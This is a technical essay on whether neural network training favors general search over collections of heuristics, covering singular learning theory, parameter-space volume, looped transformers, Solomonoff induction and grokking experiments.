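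A network trained only on the mixed images classified about 95 percent of them correctly. It also scored over 50 percent on digits alone and on patterns alone, where guessing would give 10 percent, so it had learned to use both clues. A preference for the simplest sufficient solution would seem to predict that the network would learn only one. The post cites a natural parallel in dog-breed classifiers, which develop detectors for both snouts and ears.

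The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clues were not really redundant. When the researchers changed the weights to disable one circuit while preserving the other, the loss on mixed images rose noticeably, though only about a tenth as much as the loss on the disabled task. Using both clues makes the network more accurate, and a Bayesian learner also pays for extra parameters when they lower the loss enough. (These later tests used a network with additional training on the separate digits and patterns, to make the two circuits easier to measure.)

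A new heuristic can lower the loss even when the network already has a good one, because independent evidence multiplies. Suppose a network must choose between two equally common labels, and three independent clues each favor the right one at odds of 10 to 1. Together they favor it at 1,000 to 1. Networks can combine clues this way just by adding the logarithms of their odds.

The researchers had expected a cross-shaped loss like w₁²w₂², but the loss they found resembled two canyons sloping down into a common basin. Training can enter one canyon by learning one clue, then follow the slope to a solution that uses both. On the cross, training would stop when it reached either arm, since the loss there is already zero and nothing pushes it toward the center. The canyon shape therefore fits the low-hanging fruit account better than the cross does.

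However, neither clue required anything like planning. The experiment shows a network learning two shallow solutions, but there was no general method for it to learn instead.

### Circuits that arrive in pairs

Vaintrob and Panickssery also watched a small transformer learn to add numbers modulo a prime using several parallel circuits, one for each wave frequency. A purely greedy learner would find these circuits one at a time, at unrelated moments. The circuits formed in sequence, but two or three often appeared at once or very close together, which would be unlikely if each formed independently. They took this as evidence that both kinds of learning were happening, but had not yet analyzed the timing rigorously.

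It is also unclear whether these circuits count as separate heuristics. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks trained on this task all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only whole number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. If the networks work like this, the circuits are parallel parts of a single general method, each supplying one piece of the answer.

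The circuits provide some evidence about volume. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* estimated λ for networks that had learned between four and seven circuits. If every circuit added its own constrained parameters, λ would be about 75 percent higher for networks with seven circuits than for those with four, but the estimates were all within about 10 percent of each other.

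The post's explanation resembles the cross, where λ is 1/2 both at the center and on either arm. If a few circuits are enough to keep the loss low, the others can vary without much effect, so a network could contain many overlapping heuristics with little increase in λ. According to the post, this should happen only when regularization, the pressure training puts on the size of the weights, is of middling strength. The real loss is also more complicated, because more circuits make the network substantially more accurate. The explanation doesn't extend to rules that each handle different tasks, since none of them can replace another.

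### What search costs to run

Vendrov's case against learned search concerns computation, not volume or reachability. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best, and objects that the compression argument doesn't account for the computation this requires. The shortest programs are often very slow. Bogosort, for instance, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items.

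Human programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive and computer time is cheap. Training a network, by contrast, searches for whatever performs best within limits on computation and memory. Vendrov illustrates these limits with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Every operation used to compare plans could have gone into a better direct policy.

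Checking every route through a maze can quickly use up Vendrov's budget of 5 billion operations. If evaluating one route takes 10,000 operations, the budget allows 500,000 evaluations, enough to cover every route through 18 two-way forks but not 19. Running a thousand rules that take 10,000 operations each would use only 10 million. A good search examines far fewer routes, but it needs memory to keep track of them and a way to judge which are promising.

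This argument concerns the loss L in the free energy, not λ. Where shortcuts exist, a network that uses its budget for search has a higher loss than one that uses the shortcuts. A planner could therefore be disfavored even if it had fewer parameters and training could reach it easily.

Vendrov allowed for exceptions from the start. In randomized mazes, shortcuts are scarce and a preference for simplicity could favor a general-purpose optimizer. Evolution is another exception, because a small genome has to describe a brain. Vendrov saw no such bottleneck in current networks but thought future training methods might create one.

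Part of the disagreement with Wentworth is about what "search" means, because Wentworth's broader definition includes solving a problem by breaking it into subproblems. Vendrov thought people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, and so called human thinking not very search-like. Another commenter objected that search seems central to what humans can do. Vendrov answered that humans succeed mainly by accumulating knowledge through culture, and offered AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, as a strong performer that probably doesn't compare many options before acting. The commenter replied that a bundle of heuristics could not build a steam engine without a long process of trial and error, and wondered whether they disagreed only because they defined search differently. Vendrov agreed that this was probably the reason.

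In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov later conceded that general methods for producing guides reduce the computation search needs across many goals, which weakens the objection about computation. Vendrov added this point to the original post's list of caveats but still rejected the compression argument. The concession therefore rests on search being useful enough to justify the computation it needs, not on search being compact.

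## Does the answer depend on whether the network can loop?

The argument that search is compact began with short programs, which can carry out long computations by running the same few instructions repeatedly. A network can't always reuse its weights this way. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, a 300-character program gets past 10,000 forks by repeating a loop thousands of times. A feedforward network passes its signals through each layer only once. If it handles one fork at a time, it needs a separate set of weights for each fork, and 10,000 sets of weights take up far more space than the 10,000-bit list of turns that the search was supposed to replace.

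In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a participant named Kaarel points out that a function can have a small program but no small circuit (a fixed arrangement of operations without loops), because the program may run for a long time.

### What an unrolled loop costs

Unrolling a loop means giving each pass its own copy of the instructions. *DeepLoop* (2026) points out that unrolling requires more weights in ordinary transformers, the architecture of most language models, because each added layer has its own. A recurrent network instead reuses the same weights by feeding its output back into them.

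A transformer applies the same weights at every position in its input, so one copy of them can examine many junctions of a maze in parallel. But within a single pass it can't feed a layer's output back into the same layer, so steps that depend on each other need separate layers. Writing out its reasoning gives it a loop, because each word it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass through all the layers. Vendrov accepted Wentworth's recursion argument only for recurrent networks, but a transformer that reasons in writing can also run the same search repeatedly.

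The earlier invented count shows how much looping can matter. Rules needed 60 fixed parameters per task, while a search needed 10 per task plus 1,000 shared ones. Suppose those 1,000 carry out one step of the search, and the search takes k steps. For T tasks, a feedforward network needs 1,000k + 10T parameters and a recurrent network needs 1,000 + 10T. Suppose a transformer needs 200 extra parameters to write down the state of the search and read it back. The rules don't loop, so they need 60T parameters in every architecture. The table gives the number of tasks at which search and rules need equally many parameters.

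| Steps in the search | Feedforward network | Recurrent network | Transformer that writes out each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 24 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 24 |

With 100 tasks and ten steps, the rules have 6,000 fixed parameters, the unrolled search has 11,000, and the recurrent search has 2,000. The same search algorithm is therefore much less degenerate than the rules when it is unrolled and much more degenerate when it is recurrent.

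Reusing a weight makes it more sensitive, because an error in it affects every step. If the errors from ten steps add up, each shared weight is ten times as sensitive, and specifying it at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ takes about 10 bits instead of 6.6. The recurrent search's 1,000 shared weights then need about 10,000 bits, compared with 66,000 for the unrolled copies. The break-even point for the recurrent network rises from 20 tasks to 30, still far below 200.

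The number of copies depends on how many steps have to happen in sequence, which can be far fewer than the obvious program takes. A method that joins short routes into longer ones can double their length at each step, so it needs only 14 steps to cover 10,000 forks. It must track routes between many pairs of junctions at once, but a transformer can do that with extra computation instead of extra weights. Unrolling therefore requires the most copies for searches that can't run in parallel.

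Unrolling also makes a search harder to learn. Gradient descent adjusts each layer's weights separately, so training has to find the same step again in each layer where the search uses it.

### Storing the same facts twice

Looking up facts provides a simple test of what a repeated step requires, although it isn't search. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model has to look up Bob's mother and then her boss. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small transformers on such questions about up to 250,000 invented people, with 17 relations such as "mother" and "boss".

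A model could memorize every two-step answer separately, which would take about 17 times as much storage as the single facts. With a loop, it could store one copy of the facts and use it for both steps. Without a loop, it could store one copy in its earlier layers and another in its later layers. Earlier work had found that transformers can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. Given that limit, the two-copy solution best fitted the performance of models that answered in a single pass. The performance of models that wrote out the intermediate person was closer to what one copy would allow.

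The models' mistakes supported this interpretation. Models that answered in a single pass could not use a fact in the first or second step unless training had used it in that step, even if they had learned it from a one-step question. Models that wrote out the intermediate person sometimes could. But the evidence is indirect. Johnston and colleagues measured a capacity of about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, not 2, and they couldn't reliably find the intermediate person in the models' internal signals.

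In another experiment, with only four relations, small models memorized each two-step answer separately and never learned to combine facts, even though two copies of the facts would have needed about half as much storage. Johnston and colleagues suggest that training got stuck because memorized answers filled the models early on, so learning single facts would have required forgetting some of those answers and temporarily doing worse.

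Writing out the intermediate steps helps more when the chain of lookups is longer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives constructions for a one-layer transformer in which answering in one pass requires either a very wide layer or internal vectors whose size grows as R^k, where R is the number of relations and k is the number of steps. When the model writes out the steps, the size grows only in proportion to R, plus a small amount for each step. With ten relations and three steps, R^k is 1,000 and R is 10. Writing out the steps also did better in the paper's experiments.

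### How many bits it takes to locate a network

These examples compare particular solutions. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived a more general relationship between the volume of a solution and how well a learner predicts. The learner is Bayesian and starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers all parameter settings within a large box equally likely. It predicts a series of N yes-or-no labels, updating after each one. For any network w* in the box and any tolerance ε,

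learner's total error ≤ total error of w* + C(w*, ε) + Nε

Both errors are expected cross-entropies, measured in bits. Cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to encode the true labels using the predicted probabilities. C(w*, ε) is the number of bits needed to locate the function that w* computes. If a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the box computes that function to within ε, then C is 1,000.

To prove the bound, we start from the learner's total error, which is −log₂ of the average probability that networks in the box assign to the whole series of labels. This average can only fall if we drop the terms for all networks except the fraction 2^(−C) that match w*. For each label, a matching network's probability is at least 2^(−ε) times that of w*, so for the whole series of N labels it is at least 2^(−Nε) times that of w*. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C−Nε) times the probability that w* assigns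 to the series, and taking −log₂ of both gives the bound.

Suppose w* is a planner with C = 1,000 at a tolerance of 0.001 bits. Over a million examples, the learner's error exceeds the planner's by at most 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 bits, or 0.002 bits per example.

The bound doesn't require the examples to come from a fixed distribution. It would still hold if someone moved the cheese out of the corner halfway through, although the learner could make many mistakes before it adjusted. The bound also applies to every network in the box, including one made of rules, so we can't use it to determine which kind of solution the learner relies on.

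V(ε), the volume that defines the learning coefficient, includes any network whose error is small on average over the training distribution. But C(w*, ε) includes only networks that stay within ε of w* on every possible input, or at least on every input that might come up. A planner and a set of rules that agree on all the training mazes can both count toward the same V(ε), but C(w*, ε) separates them if they disagree anywhere else.

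The stricter test also removes some of the freedom described earlier. If one signal equals the sum of two others only on the training data, the resulting free directions may disappear when we consider all inputs. A rule that operates on 1 percent of errands loses its discount too, because an error on a rare errand counts in full. C(w*, ε) should therefore be larger than −log₂ V(ε) when w* predicts perfectly. (Bushnaq's post expects it to be smaller, which appears to be a slip.)

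C(w*, ε) therefore favors rarely used rules less than V(ε) does. But training data cannot rule out a network that errs only on inputs outside that data. The solution the learner favors after training still depends on volume measured on the training data, while C(w*, ε) only limits the total error.

### Do short programs fill more of parameter space?

Bushnaq derives a similar bound for a learner that considers every program of a fixed length equally likely and runs each with limited time and memory. This is a computable version of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers all possible programs. If the fixed length is 1,000 bits and a program needs only 100, the other 900 bits can take any value, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ versions of it. A program that needs 110 bits has only 2⁸⁹⁰ versions, about a thousand times fewer. The learner therefore favors short programs without an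 explicit rule, and the unused bits act like free parameters.

One of Bushnaq's two conjectures is that the program learner predicts about as well as the network learner, apart from a fixed penalty for describing the architecture and a small loss of precision. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, since a computer with enough time can simulate any network. The other conjecture is the converse, that the network learner predicts about as well as the program learner, apart from a fixed penalty for building a program interpreter out of weights. Wentworth's argument depends on something like this converse, because Wentworth assumes that a short search program takes up a lot of parameter space.

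Bushnaq expects the converse to fail for arbitrary architectures. The proof of the error bound works for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and a uniform prior over polynomials is unlikely to behave like a uniform prior over programs. Many architectures can't run arbitrary programs. Recurrent networks and transformers that reason step by step can, within limits on time and memory, and Bushnaq originally thought this would be enough for the converse to hold.

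But the unused parameters caused a problem in the proof for transformers. A program can leave its spare bits unread, whereas a spare weight may add unwanted signals to the computation if it takes the wrong value. Other weights have to block it to make it harmless at every value, and those weights are then no longer free to vary. In Bushnaq's attempts, each bit of program kept requiring more than one bit of parameter space. At 1.5 bits, for example, a 2,400-bit search program would need 3,600 bits plus the interpreter, and the excess would keep growing with the length of the program.

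*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) shows how short a transformer's description can be when one can design the prior. It constructs transformers whose weights act as an interpreter for a program stored in a series of vectors placed before the input. If all the layers share weights, the network's description length can be close to the program's length, plus a small term that grows with the logarithm of the available memory. With a simple encoding and no sharing, the description length grows in proportion to both the memory and the maximum running time, because a longer run needs more layers. If the program is stored in the feedforward layers instead, the description length grows with the square of the program's length, so even a network with a loop may be an inefficient place to store a program.

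Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a result in the direction of Bushnaq's first conjecture, for programs with unlimited time and memory. They construct a single program that picks parameters at random, to ever greater precision, and generates data from the resulting model. The probability of it producing a given data series is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability under the Bayesian model, however long the series is. The Solomonoff code length for the data is therefore at most the free energy, nL + λ log n plus lower-order terms, plus a constant.

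Because this is only an upper bound, a low λ guarantees a short code, but the result doesn't settle the converse conjecture that a short program has a low λ.

Some evidence for the converse comes from feedforward networks. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that functions a narrow network can compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wider network's parameter space. Narrow networks are closely related to small circuits, so this supports a preference for small circuits. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether the preference extends to all short programs. *proof idea slt to ait* similarly suggested that λ measures something like circuit size in feedforward networks, and something like program length in networks that feed their outputs back in. Bushnaq has since replaced that sketch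 because it contained many mistakes.

Others doubt that the comparison with Solomonoff induction is useful. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that a theory of universal prediction is no substitute for studying the particular assumptions built into neural networks. Kaarel expects many combinations of architecture and prior to generalize badly. In a rough calculation that Kaarel did not fully trust, one kind of infinitely wide network behaved more like a polynomial fit than like a learner that favors small circuits. I find these doubts persuasive for networks in general, but less so for networks that can run a loop, because Shaw and colleagues have shown that compact encodings exist for them.

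### Having a loop and learning to use it

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that transformers that ran the same layers repeatedly learned to combine facts in ways that went beyond their training, which ordinary transformers struggled to do. The looped models first memorized answers, then learned to answer new questions like those in training, and only later generalized more broadly. Running the loop too many times made their predictions worse, which limited how long a chain of facts they could handle.

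But loops do not always help. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) trained looped transformers and ordinary eight-layer ones on 5,000 single facts and 10,000 sentences that combined two facts. Doubling the number of combined sentences improved accuracy on new questions that resembled the training data, but not on questions outside that distribution. Earlier transformers with shared weights had succeeded with about 7 to 13 combined sentences per fact, compared with four here after doubling, so the amount of data may explain the difference.

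Large models without such loops can do poorly on questions that require even one extra step. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), answered about 50 percent of very simple two-step questions correctly, where guessing would give 33.3 percent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of this advantage over guessing.

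Shaw and colleagues provide the clearest example of training failing to find a compact solution. They trained transformers to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and penalized the number of bits needed to specify the weights. This penalty resembles a preference for volume, since weights that tolerate more uncertainty take fewer bits to specify. The objective strongly favored a solution that the researchers built by hand, which took about 870 bits and was perfect on strings outside the training distribution. Gradient descent from random weights instead found a solution that took about 2.8 million bits. It was perfect on the training data but got only 60.4 percent of the strings outside the training distribution right.

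### Which architectures favor search most?

The compactness argument is strongest for recurrent networks and looped transformers on tasks that need many steps in sequence. These networks store a repeated step once, however often they use it. They can also run longer on harder problems, which avoids the limit that Pendurkar and colleagues proved for circuits of fixed size.

The argument is nearly as strong for transformers that write out their reasoning, if training teaches them to write useful intermediate steps. But the model must either put everything the next step needs into words or work it out again. Johnston and colleagues suggest that more compact storage might help explain why some very small reasoning models do well in mathematics, but did not test this.

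The argument is weakest for feedforward networks and for transformers that answer in a single pass. If the search needs only a few steps, or can run mostly in parallel, it may still be smaller than the rules. Otherwise, the extra copies of the search step can cancel all the savings from reusing the search across tasks. If such a network does search, it would more plausibly look a few steps ahead and rely on heuristics for the rest.

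## Does training pick solutions in proportion to their volume?

In a looped network, a planner may take up far more of parameter space than the competing rules. This affects the outcome only if training tends to find solutions that take up more space. Ideal Bayesian learning does, but nobody trains large networks that way.

### Sampling compared with going downhill

The simplest learner that picks solutions by volume draws parameter settings at random until one fits all the training data. Suppose every setting that fits implements either a planner or a set of rules, and that the planner settings fill 2⁻⁴⁰ of parameter space while the rule settings fill 2⁻⁴². The learner needs about 900 billion draws on average, and it finds the planner four times out of five.

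Gradients can make this kind of sampling less wasteful. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes gradient descent with the right amount of random noise added to each step. In the long run, the chance of finding the network in a given valley of the loss is proportional to the Bayesian probability of that whole valley, which depends on its width as well as its depth. Scherlis and Belrose point out that deep networks would have to be trained for an unrealistically long time before this held.

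Ordinary training starts at a random point and goes downhill, so its chance of reaching a solution depends on the share of starting points that lead there. Suppose a network with one parameter has two solutions. The first has a flat floor 0.1 wide, which training reaches from 30 percent of starting points. The second has a flat floor 0.01 wide, which training reaches from the other 70 percent. Sampling in proportion to volume would yield the first solution ten times out of eleven, while gradient descent would yield it three times out of ten.

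Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian sampling inside a single valley. If the loss is 100 times as curved in one direction as in another, a Bayesian learner's settings spread 10 times as widely in the gentle direction. Without noise, gradient descent approaches the bottom in each direction at a rate proportional to the curvature in that direction. By the time it has halved the distance in the gentle direction, it has halved the distance in the steep one 100 times. The endpoints of many such runs would spread nearly 10³⁰ times as widely in the gentle direction.

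The noise in stochastic gradient descent doesn't generally make training pick solutions in proportion to their volume, because the noise is stronger in steeper directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that training with a constant step size can approximate Bayesian sampling, but only with suitable settings. In practice, training also stops early and usually includes weight decay.

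Scherlis and Belrose separate the effect of volume from everything else. For two regions A and B with equally low training loss,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio).

P is the chance that training ends in a region, and density is that chance divided by the region's volume. For a Bayesian learner the density term is zero. One proposed version of the volume hypothesis is that, for suitable choices of A and B, the volume term is larger than the density term even at the end of training.

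Training need not pick solutions in proportion to their volume. In Vaintrob and Panickssery's guessing example, a single algorithm had 32 times the volume of a pair of circuits, but a learner that kept each useful circuit found the pair in about a sixteenth as many guesses. If we take the pair to be 16 times as likely as the single algorithm, its probability per unit volume (its density) must be 16 × 32 = 512 times as high. In bits, volume contributes −5 and density +9, for a net of +4 in the pair's favor.

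### Evidence from trained classifiers

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained the same network 10,000 to a million times from different random starts. They stopped each run once the network classified every training example correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated each function's Bayesian probability using Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks.

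The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several architectures and for image and film-review tasks. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the data could differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported similar agreement on a small logical task, but noted possible signs that the two sets of probabilities sometimes diverge.

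This is good evidence that volume matters in small, wide classifiers. But Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to every training and test image, so this kind of experiment can't distinguish a planner from a set of rules that makes the same moves.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, argue that because volumes differ by so many orders of magnitude, other influences on training should be secondary. This would be convincing if those influences were modest, but the difficulty of reaching a solution can also grow exponentially, as it does when many parameters have to be right before the loss falls at all.

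Experiments that don't rely on infinitely wide networks have produced conflicting results. Pakman and colleagues report that Peleg and Hein, using at most 32 training examples, found that randomly sampled networks generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and usually found that networks that generalized about as well as trained ones, or better, made up most of the low-loss volume.

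Pakman and colleagues' own experiments fell in between, with 30, 300 and 600 examples. The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the data grew. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The researchers estimated volumes with a random walk that increasingly avoids accuracy levels it has already visited, so it also reaches rare ones.

Their result resolves much of the conflict about accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that training samples solutions in proportion to their volume. More data rules out more of the solutions that generalize badly, so two quite different ways of choosing among the remaining solutions could yield equally accurate ones.

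### What Adam changes

Developers usually train large language models with Adam or a variant, which adjusts each parameter's step size according to its recent gradients. Mingard and colleagues found that Adam also roughly matched Bayesian sampling, with small differences that depended on settings such as batch size.

Zhang and colleagues found that training with Adam or Entropy-SGD can break the correlation between a solution's flatness and its accuracy on new data. The total volume of weights that produce the function, weighted by the distribution of starting weights, still predicted accuracy. Flatness describes the loss around one point, and rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can change it without changing the function. The finding is therefore evidence against using flatness as a substitute for volume, but not against using volume to predict accuracy.

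Scherlis and Belrose give a reason to think that Adam weakens the effect of volume. Adam loosely approximates natural gradient descent, which measures its steps by how much the network's function changes rather than how much its parameters change. With steps measured this way, the number of parameter settings that produce a function matters less to whether training finds it. They suggest this might explain why Adam often generalizes worse than plain gradient descent, but they did not test it.

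### What direct volume estimates add

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) proposes testing the volume hypothesis by checking whether the solutions gradient descent finds have much larger volumes than other candidate solutions. Scherlis and Belrose made one such comparison using an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for poor performance on held-out images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned copy generalized worse.

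The poisoned copy had the larger volume for much of training, then fell below the normal copy at around 30,000 steps. Normal training ended in the larger of the two regions, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the researchers reached the smaller region by changing the loss, so we can't infer from the comparison how often normal training would have ended there. Finding that out would require measuring the volume of starting points that lead to each behavior, which they leave to future work. We also don't know how close their volume estimates are to the true values.

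### When degeneracy holds training in place

Degeneracy can influence gradient descent even if training doesn't sample by volume. The gradient for a parameter depends on how the parameter affects the network's outputs and how those outputs affect the loss. Moving along a free direction doesn't change the outputs, so the gradient in that direction is zero, however badly the outputs fit the data. In a nearly degenerate region the gradient is small, so training can stay there for a long time.

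Suppose a network has to output 1 by multiplying two weights that both start at 0.001, with a loss of (1 − w₁w₂)². The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly at first. With very small steps, each weight takes about 3 units of training time to reach 0.5. If the network multiplies three weights instead, the gradient for each is proportional to the product of the other two, and the same growth takes about 500 units. The starting region is more degenerate with three weights, and training stays there more than 150 times as long.

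A Bayesian learner also favors degenerate regions, but with enough data it moves out of one whose loss is too high. Gradient descent can remain stuck there however many examples it has, because more data does not enlarge the gradient of the average loss.

This effect can't favor a planner over a set of rules, or the reverse, once training has reached either one, because the gradient is zero at the bottom of any valley, but it could matter earlier. A planner whose parts are useful only together resembles the product of three weights, since each part gets almost no gradient until the others work. Meanwhile, simple rules can start lowering the loss, which shrinks the remaining errors and the gradient that could have built the planner. Degeneracy would then favor the rules even if the finished planner had the larger volume.

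### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who worked on the study with Mingard, thinks gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse objects instead that the theory doesn't explain which functions a network prefers. A function with a low λ isn't necessarily simple. That depends on how the architecture maps parameters to functions, and the theory includes no assumptions about this mapping.

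In Skalse's example, a learner fits polynomials up to x⁴ using 15 parameters. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two others, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ pass through the point (1, 1), and most people would consider the first simpler.

Representing f(x) = 1 requires an x⁴ coefficient near zero. If we draw every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1, that coefficient falls within 0.01 of zero 1 percent of the time. Representing f(x) = x⁴ requires a constant term near zero. The constant term is a product of five parameters, so it falls within 0.01 of zero about 51 percent of the time. The more complicated function, x⁴, therefore has more volume.

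(Skalse attributes this to a lower λ, but λ is the same for both functions. Near zero, a product of five parameters contributes 1/2, just as a single parameter does. As with the cross-shaped loss, the difference lies in logarithmic factors, which are large at practical tolerances. The criticism still applies to volume.)

In the comments, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than its data seems to justify can generalize at all, which Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't answer this, but argued that it makes the question more precise through a formula for the expected error on new data:

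error ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

Here L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution, ν is the singular fluctuation, and n is the number of examples. We then have to explain why networks trained on natural data have low L₀, λ and ν. Skalse accepted that this was an advance, but expected to learn more by studying the map from parameters to functions. Skalse also agreed with another commenter that the polynomial example is pathological, and that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks.

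λ measures how many bits it takes to refine a setting that is already almost right, and Murfet also cautioned against treating it as the size of a large region. The region's overall size enters the free energy only as a constant, but Wentworth's argument concerns total volume, so it depends on that constant too.

Another comment on Skalse's post shows that complicated functions must have little volume in any architecture that is simple to describe, because functions with a large volume have short descriptions. But simple functions can have little volume too. The comment's example is a function with a loop, which a feedforward network can't easily express. A planner could also be simple but have little volume.

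### Small weights and short descriptions

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov offered an alternative explanation that doesn't involve volume. He argued that networks generalize because gradient descent with weight decay finds weights with a small norm, measured by the sum of their squares. Weights with a small norm don't necessarily have a short description. If 100 units carry the same signal, one weight of 1 can pass it on at a squared norm of 1, while 100 weights of 0.01 can pass it on at a squared norm of 0.01. Weight decay favors the 100 small weights, even though the single weight is easier to describe.

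Vladimir Nesov had answered a similar argument in the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Nesov argues that gradient descent doesn't have to measure description length to favor short descriptions. It starts at a random point and selects by behavior, so it tends to find behaviors that cover more of parameter space, which Nesov expects to be the simpler ones. This argument relies on the assumption that Skalse's polynomial violates.

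Weight decay can be treated as part of how we measure volume, rather than as a competing influence. In Bayesian terms, a penalty on squared weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centered on zero, which makes regions near zero count for more. However, Musat notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) that developers usually train large networks with a modified form of weight decay that lacks this interpretation.

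Bushnaq suggested that small norms and simplicity might be related through a network's features. McDougall and colleagues calculate the curvature of the loss at a perfect solution from how strongly the output responds to each parameter:

curvature between parameters j and k ∝ Σₓ (∂f/∂Θⱼ)(∂f/∂Θₖ)

The sum runs over the training inputs x. Each derivative acts as a feature, and the sum measures how much two features overlap, so fewer or smaller independent features make the basin broader. Bushnaq guessed that weight decay discourages parts of a network from exchanging information, which leaves fewer independent features. Vendrov replied that a rough equivalence between small norm and short description would be a crux, but Bushnaq had only hinted at such an equivalence.

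The two-weight network shows both the appeal of this idea and a gap in it. For the loss (1 − w₁w₂)², the curvature across the valley is 2(w₁² + w₂²), twice the squared norm of the weights. Weights of 1 and 1 give a curvature of 4, while weights of 10 and 0.1 give about 200. Weight decay shrinks the norm, so it moves the network toward the flattest part of the valley. But the network computes the same function everywhere on the valley floor, so the function's description length doesn't change.

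Musat proved a closer connection between norm and description length for looped transformers whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step δ. Such a network can't keep lowering its norm by splitting a weight into smaller pieces, because no nonzero weight can be smaller than δ. A small norm therefore means few nonzero weights. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for a function, the position of each nonzero weight can store about log₂ K bits of that program. The smallest possible squared norm is then approximately

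δ² · K / log₂ K

for very long programs. By this formula, a million-bit program needs about 50,000 weights of size δ.

In these networks, the smallest norm and the shortest description nearly coincide, which answers part of Vendrov's objection. But the theorem concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find. In Shaw and colleagues' experiment on counting ones, gradient descent missed a compact solution that its objective strongly favored.

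A small norm doesn't guarantee a large volume either. Musat considered a looped network that grows without limit, with each weight drawn independently at random. Depending on the distribution, either almost none of the networks have a small norm, or almost none ever produce an output. Musat's result supports a preference for short programs among minimum-norm networks, but not Wentworth's claim that training favors short programs because they fill more of parameter space.

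### Which step survives

The last step of Wentworth's argument is true as stated, since a learner that samples good solutions in proportion to their volume finds larger ones more often. Gradient descent does not sample exactly this way. For small classifiers, the evidence supports the weaker claim that very large differences in volume strongly influence which function training finds.

Extending this to planners and rules in large models requires two untested assumptions. The first is that the architecture gives the planner more volume than the rules. Skalse's polynomial shows that we can't infer this from the planner's simplicity. The second is that this advantage in volume outweighs any difference in how easily training reaches the two solutions. I find this one harder to accept, because if a planner becomes useful only when complete, the gradient toward it would be weak and few starting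 points would lead to it.

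## Which wins in small experiments, the general method or the specialized ones?

Researchers can often tell which kind of solution a small network has learned because they know the candidates beforehand. Each task below has a general solution that also works on cases outside the training data and a more specialized one that doesn't. Three of the studies also include estimates of the learning coefficient λ, so we can check whether training reached the more degenerate solution.

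### A lookup table gives way to an algorithm

Addition modulo 53 works like a clock with 53 hours, so 50 + 10 gives 7. There are 53 × 53 = 2,809 possible sums. A network trained on some of them could store the answers as a lookup table, or it could learn a method of adding that also gets the other sums right. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that transformers do both in turn. They first fit the training sums while failing on the rest, and then, after much more training, abruptly start getting the rest right. Researchers call this delayed switch "grokking".

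Cullen and colleagues treat grokking as a choice between two basins. Both fit the training sums almost perfectly, so λ determines which one a Bayesian learner favors. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units from 100 random starts. Accuracy on the training sums reached its maximum almost at once, while accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low for a long time. The estimated λ rose and then fell, and held-out accuracy rose sharply during the fall. They estimated λ from the training sums alone, so the connection with held-out accuracy isn't built into the measurement.

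They also tracked the total curvature of the loss. At first it peaked and fell along with λ, but after the network had generalized, it rose again while λ kept falling until it leveled off. Someone who measured only curvature would have concluded that the final solution was becoming less degenerate.

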